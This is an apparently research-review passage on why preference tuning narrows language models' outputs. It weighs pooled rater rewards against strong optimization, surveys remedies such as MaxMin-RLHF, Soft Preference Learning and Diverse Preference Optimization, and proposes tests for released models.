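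Shapira and colleagues suggest one way to vary whose judgments count. They conjecture, but do not test, that if raters favour responses that match their own beliefs, people who judge answers to their own prompts should produce rewards that favour sycophancy more than independent judges do. Testing this would require only a second set of raters for the same prompts, with the reward model's training and β unchanged.

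### One-sided training with flipped labels

Dierking and colleagues came closest to a crossed experiment with trained language models, because they varied both the labels and the strength of optimization. Their questions come from CDEval, a set of 2,953 everyday decisions covering six cultural values, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it open. They trained Llama 3.1 towards each side of each value, for twelve runs per setting. Averaging over both sides largely cancels the base model's own leanings.

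They trained reward models on three sets of labels. In the first, every label favoured the chosen side. In the second and third, they flipped the labels on a random 25% and 45% of the questions, respectively. They then tuned language models against each reward model at values of β from 0.2 down to 0.001. The table gives the percentage of held-out questions on which the tuned model, under a neutral prompt, gave a higher probability to the chosen side's action.

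| Labels favouring the chosen side | β = 0.2 | β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 52% | 92% |
| 75% | 58% | 93% |
| 55% | 47% | 70% |

Under strong optimization, a 75% majority had the same effect as unanimity, because reward models trained on 75% majorities ranked the majority's action higher on nearly every question, including new ones. The tuned model therefore received almost the same signal as it would have from unanimous labels.

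The 70% in the bottom row is the share of questions on which the tuned models were more likely to choose the majority's action. It doesn't mean that they still express the minority's view 30% of the time, because a 51–49 lean counts the same as 99–1. Averaged over the values, the reward models trained on 55% majorities ranked the majority's action higher on about two thirds of held-out questions, which is close to the tuned models' 70%. Probably the tuned models followed the reward on each question, and the reward often favored the minority's action. If so, the models would side with the minority on some questions but would give the same answer each time they were asked the same question.

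The β values in this study also can't be compared directly with those in the examples above. With ample data, a 75% majority gives a reward gap of 1.10. Here the typical gaps were between 0.03 and 0.26, because each reward model was trained on only about 240 pairs, for six or seven steps. The optimum depends on the gap divided by β, so a gap of 0.2 at β = 0.02 has the same effect as a gap of 1.0 at β = 0.1. With unanimous labels, the models did become strongly one-sided at about β = 0.02. Experimenters should therefore publish the reward gaps along with β.

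With weak optimization (β = 0.2), the models mostly stayed on whichever side the base model had favoured. Averaging runs in opposite directions hid this and gave figures near 50%, so those figures don't describe balanced models either. The probabilities are also unreliable, because training depended only on the relative probability of the two actions and didn't stop the model from moving probability elsewhere. At β = 0.1, the two answer letters together received only 13% of the probability. Free-form answers offer some reassurance. On a seven-point scale where 4 is balanced, a judge model rated the default answers 4.4 for β = 0.2 and 6.2 for β = 0.001.

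Because the researchers flipped labels by question, the data contains no groups of raters. Each question had one label, so nobody disagreed with anybody about the same pair. The missing row is the one with separate rewards, yet the study contains its ingredients. The runs with unanimous labels for each side are what two perfectly consistent groups would produce, and mixing their answers 75 to 25 would supply the row. The published averages allow a rough estimate, if we assume that each model always gives its more likely action:

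| Minority side's share of answers | β = 0.2 | β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled labels, 25% flipped | 42% | 7% |
| One model per side, mixed 75 to 25 | 49% | 29% |

The minority side loses 7 points from pooling under weak optimization and 22 under strong optimization, which is the kind of interaction the theory predicts. I wouldn't rely on these numbers much. They combine averages from single runs, the weak column mostly reflects the base model, and these models had a full set of labels, whereas a real minority group would have supplied a quarter of that number. But the calculation suggests that someone with the saved checkpoints could fill in the missing row in an afternoon.

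The training also affected steerability. After supervised fine-tuning towards one side, Llama 3.1 chose that side on almost every question, and the share of questions on which it could follow instructions to choose either side fell from 88% to 0.9%. In DPO runs with GPT-4.1 mini, the default was almost completely one-sided at every β from 2 to 0.05. The exact optimum predicts this, because unanimous labels imply an unlimited reward gap that no penalty can offset. Steerability still depended on β, staying above 80% at β = 2 and dropping below 25% at β = 0.05.

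In free-form answers from the reinforcement learning runs, however, steerability declined as training continued, and a weaker penalty (a smaller β) did not make the decline worse. On the same seven-point scale, where 7 means full compliance with the instruction, steerability fell from 6.3 to 4.3 at β = 0.1 but only to 5.4 at β = 0.001. Training steps and β are therefore not interchangeable ways to strengthen optimization, and a crossed experiment should vary one and fix the other.

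The lost ability was also easy to restore. Dierking and colleagues took the one-sided models from supervised fine-tuning and trained them only to identify which action matched which side. Steerability on multiple-choice questions rose to 95%, but on 90% of questions the models still defaulted to the side they were trained on. The recognition and steering prompts are worded alike, so some of this gain may be transfer between similar tasks. A four-cell experiment that recorded only default answers could not distinguish a one-sided habit from a lost ability.

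### Simulated raters without a tuned model

*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, by contrast, compares pooled with separate rewards but never tunes a language model on either. It simulates three groups of 20 raters who prefer concise, detailed or technical answers and follow their group's preference 80% to 85% of the time. The researchers sorted raters into three clusters by the responses they preferred, fitted a reward to each cluster and tested the rewards on held-out raters. The pooled reward predicted 46.9% of judgments correctly, and the cluster rewards predicted 67.9%. The difference between the best-served and worst-served groups shrank from 15.9 points to 9.6.

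A pooled score of 46.9% is about what guessing would achieve. Three directly conflicting tastes could cause that, but so could a poor fit, since the reward model had 768 inputs and only about 730 training comparisons. The cluster rewards did better with even less data, which favours the conflict explanation. However, they had an advantage because the method places a rater in a cluster using the responses that rater preferred. If those responses include the judgments it then has to predict, their 67.9% is too high.

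The paper describes the result as a majority dominating two minorities. But the groups were the same size, so size can't explain why the pooled reward served one of them better. Testing whether a majority dominates would require groups of unequal size, and a comparison with random clusters of the same sizes would show how much of the gain comes from the groups themselves.

The study trained no policy, so it can't show whether any kind of answer would disappear. A pooled reward that can't predict anyone's choices may give responses nearly equal scores. If so, weak optimization would leave the variety of the output unchanged, and strong optimization would amplify mostly noise. Tuning one model on the pooled reward and one on each cluster's reward, at two or more values of β, would supply the missing half of the design.

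### Seeds and raters for a full test

Dierking and colleagues did only one training run per setting. With unanimous labels, the trained side's share was 96% at β = 0.005, 86% at 0.002 and 92% at 0.001. The dip at 0.002 may just be run-to-run variation. If so, differences of ten points between cells mean little.

Ferrara and colleagues ran three seeds per setting, and their results suggest that the versions with separate groups will need the most repetition. On the contested attribute, the 95% interval was ±0.1 points for ordinary DPO but ±16 points for the mixture of policies. If all four cells were as variable as that mixture, the interaction would be uncertain by about ±17 points with three seeds per cell and about ±8 with ten. The 70–30 population should produce an interaction of 30 points, which three seeds might detect, but a weaker interaction would need ten or more. Each repetition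 should also resample raters, rather than individual ratings, and refit the rewards, so that the error bars reflect the population the raters came from and not just these particular raters.

Suitable data is harder to find, because the experiment needs judgments with rater identities, groups defined by something other than those judgments, and responses whose viewpoints are known. Dierking and colleagues reviewed datasets for their own purposes and found that the ones with individual raters, including PRISM and the five-country dataset from Zhang and colleagues, don't label responses by perspective. CDEval has these labels but no raters. The most direct solution is to recruit people from two groups that differ on a value, have members of both judge the same CDEval questions, and repeat some of the questions later to measure consistency.

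An experimenter could run a cheaper trial now with MultiPref, which has 30,847 judgments without ties from 227 identified raters, about 136 each. Response length is easy to measure, so half of each rater's judgments could be used to sort raters into those who prefer longer answers and those who prefer shorter ones. The experimenter would then fit pooled and separate rewards to the other half and tune models at several values of β. This would fill all four cells using judgments from real raters, although length is a weak stand-in for religion or politics, and the group that prefers short answers may be small.

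## What a successful remedy shows about the cause

Papers on lost diversity often name a cause, change the training to remove it, and show that variety returns. But a successful remedy for one cause can't rule out another. In the 70–30 population, undoing either pooling or strong optimization brought response B back.

Some remedies also repair losses they weren't designed for, so a remedy's success doesn't by itself identify the cause. It is evidence about the cause only if we know what the remedy changes and which kind of diversity it restores.

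### Remedies that separate the raters

Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed in 2023, still trains on anonymous judgments, but its reward model predicts a spread of scores for each response. In one version, each response has a mean score μ and a standard deviation σ, and the predicted probability that a beats b is:

P(a preferred to b) = Φ([μ(a) − μ(b)] / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²))

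Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A second version assigns a probability to each score in a fixed list. The researchers tested both versions on HH-RLHF's helpfulness and harmlessness judgments. In the first version, the text of the responses explained 89% of the variance in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. The method had therefore detected that something unrecorded was affecting the judgments.

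The researchers scored each response cautiously, using the 1st percentile of its spread. The ordinary pooled reward preferred the response that got around a chatbot's safeguards in 25.1% of pairs. The second version preferred it in 32.1% of pairs without the cautious scoring and 13.4% with it, while its accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2%. The improvement came from the cautious scoring, since modelling the spread alone made the result worse.

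These experiments tested reward models but did not train a policy. Cautious scoring also wouldn't necessarily help a minority. In the earlier example with three responses, A and B are each some raters' last choice, while C is everyone's second. Scoring by the 1st percentile ranks C first. If the reference policy gave all three equally often, a policy trained from it at β = 0.1 would give C over 99.9% of the time. B would be as rare as before, and A would become equally rare.

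Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, fit a separate reward to each group and train one policy for whichever group is worst off:

maximize: (lowest group average of r_u(x, y)) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here r_u is the reward of group u. If the groups are unknown, the method alternates between assigning each rater to the reward that best predicts their judgments and refitting the rewards. Training then repeatedly finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the policy to raise that reward.

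In their small experiment, GPT-2 wrote film reviews for a simulated majority of 80% who wanted positive reviews and a minority of 20% who wanted short ones. Training on a single pooled reward produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin produced reviews that were both positive and short. The researchers present the long reviews as evidence that one reward can't serve both groups, but these groups barely conflict, because each is indifferent to what the other wants. Given two equally positive reviews, the majority would choose at random and the minority would choose the shorter one, which would therefore win 60% of the time. At β = 0.1, a model at the exact optimum would then produce the shorter one 98% of the time. Pooling therefore doesn't explain the long reviews by itself. The reward model may have missed the preference for brevity, or training may have fallen short of the optimum.

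They also tuned the 7-billion-parameter Tulu 2 on three datasets, each with two groups of raters simulated by GPT-4. When the majority outnumbered the minority 10 to 1, models trained on a pooled reward beat the original model 45% to 46% of the time by the minority's standards, and MaxMin models beat it 56% to 60% of the time. However, the MaxMin rewards appear to have been trained on equal numbers from each group. MaxMin's gain for the minority group was only 2 to 8 points over a pooled reward trained on an equal mix. With 50 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points.

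MaxMin also changes two things at once, because it separates the rewards and replaces an average over raters with a minimum over groups. In the 70–30 population, if each group's scores are centred on zero, training leaves a 50–50 reference policy unchanged for every β, although only 30% of raters favour B. Adding 1 to all of the minority's scores wouldn't change the predictions of their choices, but at β = 0.1 it would cut B's share to 27%, since the minority would seem better off. Comparing MaxMin with a policy trained on an average of the same group rewards would show how much of its effect comes from the minimum.

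A minority group's reward is also hard to learn from few judgments. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2026) keeps the MaxMin objective but shares one layer of the reward model across all groups. This layer extracts a few features from each response, and each group has its own weights on those features. The error in a group's reward shrinks with the size of the whole dataset, whereas in MaxMin it shrinks only with the size of the group.

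| Minority's share of the data | Film reviews, MaxMin | Film reviews, SharedRep | Maths, MaxMin | Maths, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

The scores here are averages for the minority. A MaxMin policy trained on the true rewards scored 0.81 on reviews and 0.41 on maths, where the minority wanted answers that ask guiding questions. SharedRep helped most when the minority was very small, and did worse than MaxMin on maths once the minority reached 15%. MaxMin's maths score fell from 0.24 to 0.14 as the minority's data grew from 1% to 5%, which suggests that results vary between runs by far more than the published margin of about 0.003. In both tasks the groups shared a preference, which is the situation SharedRep is designed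 for. Where SharedRep beats MaxMin, the problem it corrects is probably that the minority supplied too few judgments, rather than pooling or maximization.

The most direct way to undo pooling is to give the reward model the user as an input. For user u, the exact optimum becomes:

π(y | x, u) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y, u)/β)

Mukherjee and colleagues distinguish this kind of personalization from their own aim of one policy that is fair to every group. Personalization works only if the system can tell which group a user belongs to. Suppose it identifies the right group 80% of the time in the 70–30 population. At β = 0.1, B then makes up 38% of all answers, although only 30% of users prefer it, and a fifth of those users still get A.

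### Remedies that soften the maximization

Slocum and colleagues call their method Soft Preference Learning. It splits the KL penalty into an entropy bonus with weight α and a cross-entropy penalty with weight β:

maximize: average of r(x, y) + α · H(π) − β · H(π, π₀)

The cross-entropy H(π, π₀) is the average of −log π₀ over the responses that π gives. Setting α = β restores the ordinary objective. The exact optimum is:

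π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x)^(β/α) · exp(r(x, y)/α)

Now α alone controls how strongly the majority dominates, and the reference policy matters less when β is small relative to α. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the secular reply for the grieving user, and the reference policy gives that reply 5% of the time. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the exact optimum gives it 53% of the time. Under the ordinary objective, the optimum gives it 7% of the time at β = 1 and 75% at β = 0.1.

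In the main chat experiment, the researchers tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on HH-RLHF and drew 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. They compared their method, Soft Preference Learning, with DPO sampled at higher temperatures, which is a useful control because raising the temperature also increases variety. Soft Preference Learning offered a better trade-off in all nine combinations of three quality measures and three diversity measures, though other ways of sampling from the DPO model matched it in some of them. On the hardest school maths problems, with 128 attempts allowed, the model trained with Soft Preference Learning solved 10% more than DPO and 4% more than DPO with a raised temperature. The preference labels for the maths training came from GPT-4, so undoing the pooling of human raters can't explain that gain.

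Preference matching, which Xiao and colleagues proposed in 2024, is the special case with α = 1 and no cross-entropy penalty:

maximize: average of r(x, y) + H(π)

In theory, this method reproduces the shares implied by the reward, but it broke the small OPT-1.3B model. Perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the model is at each token, rose to 2,344, compared with about 7 under standard RLHF. The formula allows this because, without the cross-entropy penalty, the reference policy no longer keeps the enormous number of meaningless strings improbable, and the reward model never learned to score them.

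The researchers therefore applied the matching term only to text they counted as meaningful, using a probability threshold, and penalized the rest. On Llama-2-7B, the distance between the model's preferences and the reward model's fell from 2.23 to 1.57. That distance reflects the pull of the reference policy, not sharpening. Entropy also fell, from 1.05 to 0.79, which looks like a loss of diversity. But those figures are too small for whole responses, so they are probably averages per token, and the average response grew from 108 tokens to 254. Multiplied by length, entropy rose, so whether the remedy seems to succeed depends on which measure is used.

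GX-Chen and colleagues leave the penalty alone and change the rewards. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), takes a good response z that is common under the reference policy as an anchor. Every other response y above a quality threshold gets a new reward:

new reward of y = r(x, z) + β · log[π₀(z | x)/π₀(y | x)]

The rarity bonus exactly offsets the reference policy's preference for the anchor reply z. With β = 0.1, a religious reply that is ten times less likely than the anchor under the reference policy gets the anchor's reward plus 0.23, which makes the two replies equally likely at the optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues tested the method on language models and on a model that designs molecules, and report more diversity with no loss of quality.

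MARA makes the responses that pass its threshold equally likely, but this doesn't necessarily restore viewpoints. If one secular reply and ten religious replies pass, the religious viewpoint gets 91% of the probability. The threshold also depends on the pooled ranking. In the three-response example, a threshold that admits A and C but not B would give A and C about half each at β = 0.1. B, the first choice of 40% of raters, would stay at 0.2%.

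Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, change the training pairs instead. They sample many responses to a prompt, score them with a reward model and set aside those near the top and those near the bottom. The preferred response in the training pair is the rarest of the good ones, and the rejected response is the most typical of the bad ones. The training loss is then that of DPO:

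minimize: −log σ(β · log[π(c | x)/π₀(c | x)] − β · log[π(d | x)/π₀(d | x)])

Here c is the preferred response, d is the rejected one and σ is the logistic function.

One experiment asked Llama 3.1 8B for a random person's first name, city of birth and occupation. Every answer in the right format earned a reward of 1, so there were no disagreeing raters and no majority to amplify. Training was online, meaning the models learned from fresh samples as they changed. The table shows the average number of different values for each attribute as a percentage of valid answers, from 10,000 attempts.

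| Model | Different values | Valid answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 24% | 46% |
| Ordinary DPO | 9% | over 99.9% |
| Diverse Preference Optimization | 54% | 99.8% |

The first row is hard to compare with the others because it has fewer valid answers, which leaves less room for repetition. Even so, DPO reduced the number of different values from about 1,100 to 850 while producing more than twice as many valid answers. The exact optimum does not change the relative odds of equally rewarded answers, so neither pooling nor sharpening explains this loss, and training must have missed the optimum. The remedy still raised variety well above the starting model's, because it rewards rare answers whatever caused the loss.

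### Setting the viewpoint shares directly

Stance-distribution matching, from Dierking and colleagues, belongs to neither family. The developer states how often each viewpoint should appear, and the objective penalizes departures from that target:

maximize: average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) − λ · KL(viewpoint shares ‖ target)

The weight λ controls the new penalty. At the optimum, each viewpoint's share is proportional to:

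(its share under ordinary tuning)^(1 − w) · (its target share)^w, where w = λ/(λ + β)

Within each viewpoint, replies keep the same relative probabilities as under ordinary tuning. Suppose the target for the grieving user is 60% secular and 40% religious, with one reply of each kind and a reference policy that gives them equal probability. At β = 0.1, ordinary tuning gives the religious reply a probability of 2%. This rises to 10% with λ = 0.1 and 32% with λ = 1. If λ stays at 1, the probability never falls below about 31%, however small β becomes.

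The remedy would work equally well whether pooling, maximization or SFT had removed the religious view, as long as the model could still produce it. Its success is therefore almost no evidence of what removed the view.

The practical version relaxes the target. One judge model picks out the prompts where a value is relevant, and another rates the stance of sampled responses on a scale. The penalty compares the ratings pooled over all those prompts with the target, so a model could avoid it by always taking one side on questions about work and the other on questions about family. Dierking and colleagues say that matching across prompts is arguably the more natural aim, but a user who repeats a question might never see the other view.

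Their evaluation is preliminary and covers two settings with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. In both, training pushed the model to one side of a rewarded value and moved its stances on a different value closer to a target. Because the reward and the target concerned different values, the task was easier than restoring a minority view that the reward itself disfavours.

### Results that would tell the causes apart

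The remedies predict different outcomes if we measure more than overall diversity. Take the 70–30 population again, where everyone picks their favourite viewpoint 90% of the time. Give each viewpoint ten equally common wordings, and suppose that all raters choose one of the ten over any of the others 55% of the time. If the rewards for viewpoint and wording simply add up, the exact optimum at β = 0.1 looks like this:

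| Training | B's share of answers | How often B's supporters get B | Top wording's share within its viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pooled reward | 0.13% | 0.13% | 45% |
| Each user gets their group's model | 30% | 100% | 45% |
| MaxMin, scores centred on zero | 50% | 50% | 45% |
| Soft Preference Learning, α = 1 | 34% | 34% | 12% |
| MARA, all 20 replies above the threshold | 50% | 50% | 10% |
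| Target of 70–30, enforced exactly | 30% | 30% | 45% |

Every remedy brings B back, so B's return doesn't identify the cause, but the last two columns are more useful. Separating the raters gets B to the people who want it but leaves the wording collapsed, because everyone shares the same mild preference in wording. Softening the maximization restores varied wording but can't direct B to the people who want it.

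The pattern still shows what a remedy repaired, which may not be what caused the problem. A stronger test applies each remedy where the other family's cause is most extreme. For a remedy that separates raters, that means very strong optimization. At β = 0.01, separate group models still give B 30% of the time, but they express each viewpoint in practically one wording. If separating raters is what restores B, it should have no effect when all raters waver, as in the matched populations described earlier.

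MaxMin is less robust than separate models. In the three-response example, suppose each group values its favourite at 1, its last choice at −1 and the compromise C at 0.2. From an even reference policy, B's share is 31% at β = 1, 11% at β = 0.1 and practically zero at β = 0.01. MaxMin keeps the groups' rewards separate but still trains a single policy to maximize reward, so at very low β the policy almost always gives the compromise.

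The corresponding test for a remedy that softens maximization is a case where pooling ranks B, the minority's favourite, last. With an even reference policy, raising α has the same effect as raising β in the original three-response example. B recovers to 25% at α = 1, which would look like a success on most diversity measures, but B never passes C. If B overtakes C, something other than softer maximization must have changed the ranking.

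A failed remedy can be more informative than a successful one. If accurate group rewards don't bring a viewpoint back at the same β, pooling those groups was not what kept it out. We can learn little about pooling from a failure with badly inferred groups, so the groups have to be accurate, and they aren't always. Chakraborty and colleagues' method sorted every simulated rater correctly by its fourth round, while the method that Ferrara and colleagues tested put nearly all of its raters into one type.

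### Noise, errors and the cost of undoing them

Some of the narrowing is worth keeping because it can offset raters' mistakes. In the 70–30 population, only 30% of raters favour B, but Soft Preference Learning with α = 1 produces B 34% of the time. The method reproduces raters' mistakes along with their preferences, and because more raters favour A, more of them choose B by mistake than the reverse.

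Slocum and colleagues found that their method worked best with α between β and 1, the value that would match the raters' shares. They suggest that noise in the judgments is one reason quality fell at higher values. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium maths problems, because concentrating on the most likely method usually works there. Variety helped only when the model had many attempts at a hard problem.

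Other remedies have similar drawbacks. When asked for five words that could appear in a story with a given title, models tuned with Diverse Preference Optimization gave answers that were 74.6% more varied than those of DPO models, but their quality score was 6.4% lower. In full stories built from those words, the most diverse setting produced 30% more distinct words and scored 7% lower. According to *SAGE* (2026), when models are trained on problems with checkable answers, loosening the penalty that ties a model to its reference policy can widen the range of solutions, but it often makes training unstable and lowers accuracy on the first attempt.

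However, the quality score can drop even when the answers are no worse, because these scores usually come from reward models, which give higher scores to the kinds of answers most raters liked. Suppose the secular and religious replies to the grieving user are equally well written. Moving from 98–2 back to 60–40 still lowers the average pooled reward by about 0.16, because more answers now express the less popular view. A fair test would count factual errors and incoherent text separately, then ask people who prefer religious replies whether the restored ones are good.

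## Judging a released model that cannot be retrained

Testing a remedy requires a training run, but most people who worry about a model's uniformity can't retrain it. What they can learn depends on their access. Anyone can sample a chatbot's answers. Some developers also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to the most likely next tokens. If the weights are public, outsiders can run the model, and occasionally an earlier checkpoint too.

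Log-probabilities help most with rare views. If a minority's answer never appears in 200 samples, the model's true rate of giving it could still be as high as 1.5%, and those samples can't distinguish that rate from one in a million. A single call that returns the log-probability of the answer's letter is often enough to tell the two apart.

### Choosing questions and sampling answers

It is best to start with questions that a survey has already asked people, such as those in OpinionQA, which pairs Pew survey questions with Americans' answers. The next step is to sort the questions by how much people disagree. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) does this by the share of people who chose the most popular answer, and finds that its remedy for one-sided answers helps mainly where that share is low. Questions on which most people agree are a useful control, because a model that gives one answer 99%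 of the time is close to public opinion if 95% of people give that answer, but far from it if only 55% do. On five-point scales, "agree" and "strongly agree" should be combined before sorting, or differences in intensity will look like opposing views.

About two hundred samples per question, each from a fresh conversation and half with the options reversed, give a usable estimate of each viewpoint's share. Diversity within a viewpoint needs a separate calculation that compares only responses on the same side, with equal numbers from each side. If the minority view appears three times in 200 samples, there is too little text to measure its diversity. Asking the model to argue for that side would produce more, but requested answers may be more or less varied than default ones.

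An outsider with access to log-probabilities can also plot the model's log-odds between two answers against the public's across many questions. At the exact optimum, the model's log-odds rise by 1/β for each unit of the raters' log-odds. A slope near 1 means the model gives majority answers about as often as people do, while a slope of 10 turns a 60–40 split into 98–2.

A steep slope is good evidence that something magnified majorities, but reward maximization is not the only possible cause. A model fine-tuned on the answers of an already one-sided model would show the same slope. Survey respondents may also differ from the raters. The slope gives no evidence about pooling, because raters who waver and raters who are firmly divided produce the same line.

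### Describing a distribution without sampling from it

The next step is to ask the model what share of people hold each view. It may describe the split far more accurately than its answers reflect it. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) first studied this with distributions stated in the prompt, in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. They told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, then made 200 separate calls. It answered A in all 200. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B every time.

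GPT-4o gave 42 in 78% of calls when asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100. When told not to pick 42, it gave 37 in 52% of calls. Five other models, including the newer GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, also gave certain numbers disproportionately often.

Raising the temperature can't produce the requested 70–30 split. The gap in log-probability between A and B was 6.5 without the 70–30 instruction and 14.75 with it, so asking for variety made the model more one-sided. Reaching 70–30 would take a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI allows at most 2. The researchers also had the model think of a random number between 0 and 1 and answer A if it was below 0.7. This failed too, because the model's numbers ranged from 0.23 to 0.65, so it always answered A.

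Across five targets of this kind, plain sampling had an average total variation distance of 0.52, and none of seven attempts to correct it brought the distance below 0.43. When the model wrote out the whole distribution, or a list of answers meant to follow it, the distance was 0.03. The prompt had already stated the target, so the model only had to repeat it to achieve this low distance.

The survey test is more convincing because its prompt didn't contain the answer. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 100 OpinionQA questions in the role of 100 different people, each described by race, sex, age, education, income and party.

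| Method | Distance from Pew's results |
|---|---|
| Role-play, 100 people per question | 0.46 |
| The same, with people matched to Pew's actual respondents | 0.48 |
| The same as the first row, with option order and wording varied | 0.36 |
| One request for the percentages | 0.22 |

They also repeated some of the role-play 50 times. For 57 of 100 combinations of person and question, GPT-4o gave the same answer every time. A description with six attributes fits many people who disagree with each other, so the answers should vary, even though a single real person would mostly repeat themselves. The third row shows that part of the apparent uniformity comes from the prompt, so sampling with one fixed prompt can overstate how uniform the model is.

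The study is weaker evidence about preference tuning than its title might suggest. In all three model families that had a base version for comparison, the tuned version was worse at sampling from stated distributions. For Qwen2.5, the average distance from the stated distribution rose from 0.20 to 0.54. Some of that gap arose because the base models had three worked examples in their prompts and the tuned ones had none, but with identical prompts the distance still rose from 0.20 to 0.46. In OLMo 2, the distance grew at every stage of post-training. However, Mistral's tuned model was also much worse than its base (0.45 against 0.20), and public descriptions of its training mention only supervised fine-tuning. An instruction to answer A 70% of the time also gives raters no opinions to disagree about. So when a model describes a distribution well but samples from it badly, the cause may be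 neither the pooling of raters nor preference tuning.

The stated-distribution test is a good control. If a model can't vary its answer even when told to, its one-sidedness on car-free streets may come from a general failure to vary rather than something specific to the minority's view.

A model's description of a distribution needs checking too. Pew publishes its results, so GPT-4o may partly have been recalling them. *BehaviorBench* (2026) likewise found that, on nine behavioural tasks, described distributions tended to be closer to human data than repeated samples were. But a model can give consistent descriptions that are wrong. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probabilities that a traveller would fly to each of 300 American airports. Each model's most likely destinations settled quickly over repeated requests,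 yet Llama models of different sizes agreed on the top five in fewer than 13% of cases, so they can't all be right.

### What verbalized sampling recovers

Asking the model for a distribution of responses can also produce varied answers. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) ask for five responses with a probability for each, and a person or program then picks among them. In creative writing, this gave 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as asking for one response at a time.

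They attribute the original collapse to typicality bias and argue that what the model collapses to depends on the request. The most typical reply to a request for a joke is a single very typical joke, while the most typical reply to a request for a distribution of jokes is a spread of them resembling what the model saw in pretraining. The formula for the exact optimum is compatible with this because it applies to each prompt separately. The raters in the grieving user example compared single replies and never judged a list of five.

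In one test, researchers had the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 continue poems at each stage of its training. The base model's diversity score was 45.4%. With direct requests, the score fell to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO, while with verbalized sampling it stayed around 30%. The DPO model therefore kept 24% of the base model's diversity with direct requests and 67% with verbalized sampling.

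Recovery of this kind shows that the tuned model can still produce the missing responses. It can't show why they became rare, because pooling, sharpening and narrow fine-tuning data can all make a response rare without removing the model's ability to write it.

A list also can't show how common each kind of reply is inside the model. Its items aren't independent draws, because each one depends on those already written. A list with two secular replies and three religious ones may have come out that way just because the model avoided repeating its first reply, so it isn't evidence of a 40–60 split.

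Asking for probabilities may add little to asking for several answers. When people rated the diversity of jokes from 1 to 4, direct requests scored 1.83, a plain request for several jokes scored 2.93, and verbalized sampling scored 3.01. The difference was larger for poems, which scored 2.07 without probabilities and 2.39 with them. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) left verbalized sampling out of its main experiments because it did no better than asking for all the answers at once. An outsider should therefore compare verbalized sampling with a plain request for a list before concluding that the model has learned a distribution.

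Banning the usual answer is a poor substitute for either. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, collected 44,782 stories from 20 models, many of which overuse names like Elara and Elias. Banning those names led the models to overuse others, much as banning 42 produced 37. Having the model draft several sets of names with probabilities, then choosing among them, cut the chance that two characters shared a name by 89%.

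### Asking for the minority view

The last test is to tell the model to answer as someone who holds the minority view, then compare the result with what such people say. The test is worth running in both multiple-choice and free-text form, because some of the one-sided models that Dierking and colleagues trained no longer picked the opposing option on request but could still argue for it in free text. If the model fails, asking it which option expresses the minority view helps distinguish inability from refusal, which may be a deliberate policy.

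The tests together give patterns like these:

| Result on contested questions | Favours | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided answers, but an accurate description, and the minority view on request | A changed default, with the knowledge intact | Pooling, sharpening, narrow fine-tuning data, imitation of another model |
| One-sided answers, and a description that omits the minority | A gap in the training text, or damage from tuning | Which of the two, unless the base model is public |
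| An accurate description, but no ability to take the minority's side | One-sided training, or a refusal policy | Whether the raters were unanimous or only a majority |
| Viewpoint shares like the public's, but repetitive wording | A magnified taste in wording, or repetitive fine-tuning data | Whether raters disagreed about style |
| Mostly the answer that most people reject | The reference policy's leaning, or raters unlike the public | How strongly training maximized the reward |
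| A compromise ranked above a minority's favourite, though fewer people put it first | Pooling | A reference policy that already liked compromises |

Only the bottom row points specifically to pooling. The Pew question about electric vehicles would be a good test, because the calculated Borda ranking of its answers put a compromise, "not too likely", first. A released model that favoured this answer would fit the pooling explanation, but it could also have inherited a habit of giving moderate answers from its base model. Ruling that out requires the reference policy.

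### Why different models sound alike

Comparing released models seems to offer another clue. Jiang and colleagues drew 50 responses to each of 100 open-ended prompts from more than 70 models, and report detailed results for 25 of those models. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's responses to a prompt was above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models produced an identical motto for a self-help page.

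Two answers to the same prompt will be fairly similar whatever they say, so comparing these figures with the 0.1 to 0.2 similarity of responses to unrelated prompts exaggerates the convergence. Schaeffer and colleagues reanalyzed the original responses and found that pairs with clearly different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a median similarity of about 0.7. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs exceeded 0.8. The original study's same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the stricter comparison still shows some convergence.

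Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 mostly newer models, and 80.5% of them used a river. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so human writers might favor it too. The researchers tried to check this with a small pilot, but suspected that language models had written most of the crowdsourced "human" answers.

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) includes a human baseline. The average similarity was 0.66 between responses from different people, 0.75 between responses from different models and 0.86 between responses from one model. Basque was the exception, where people's responses were more alike than the models'. Models therefore seem to be more uniform than people, but by a smaller margin than the comparison with unrelated text suggests.

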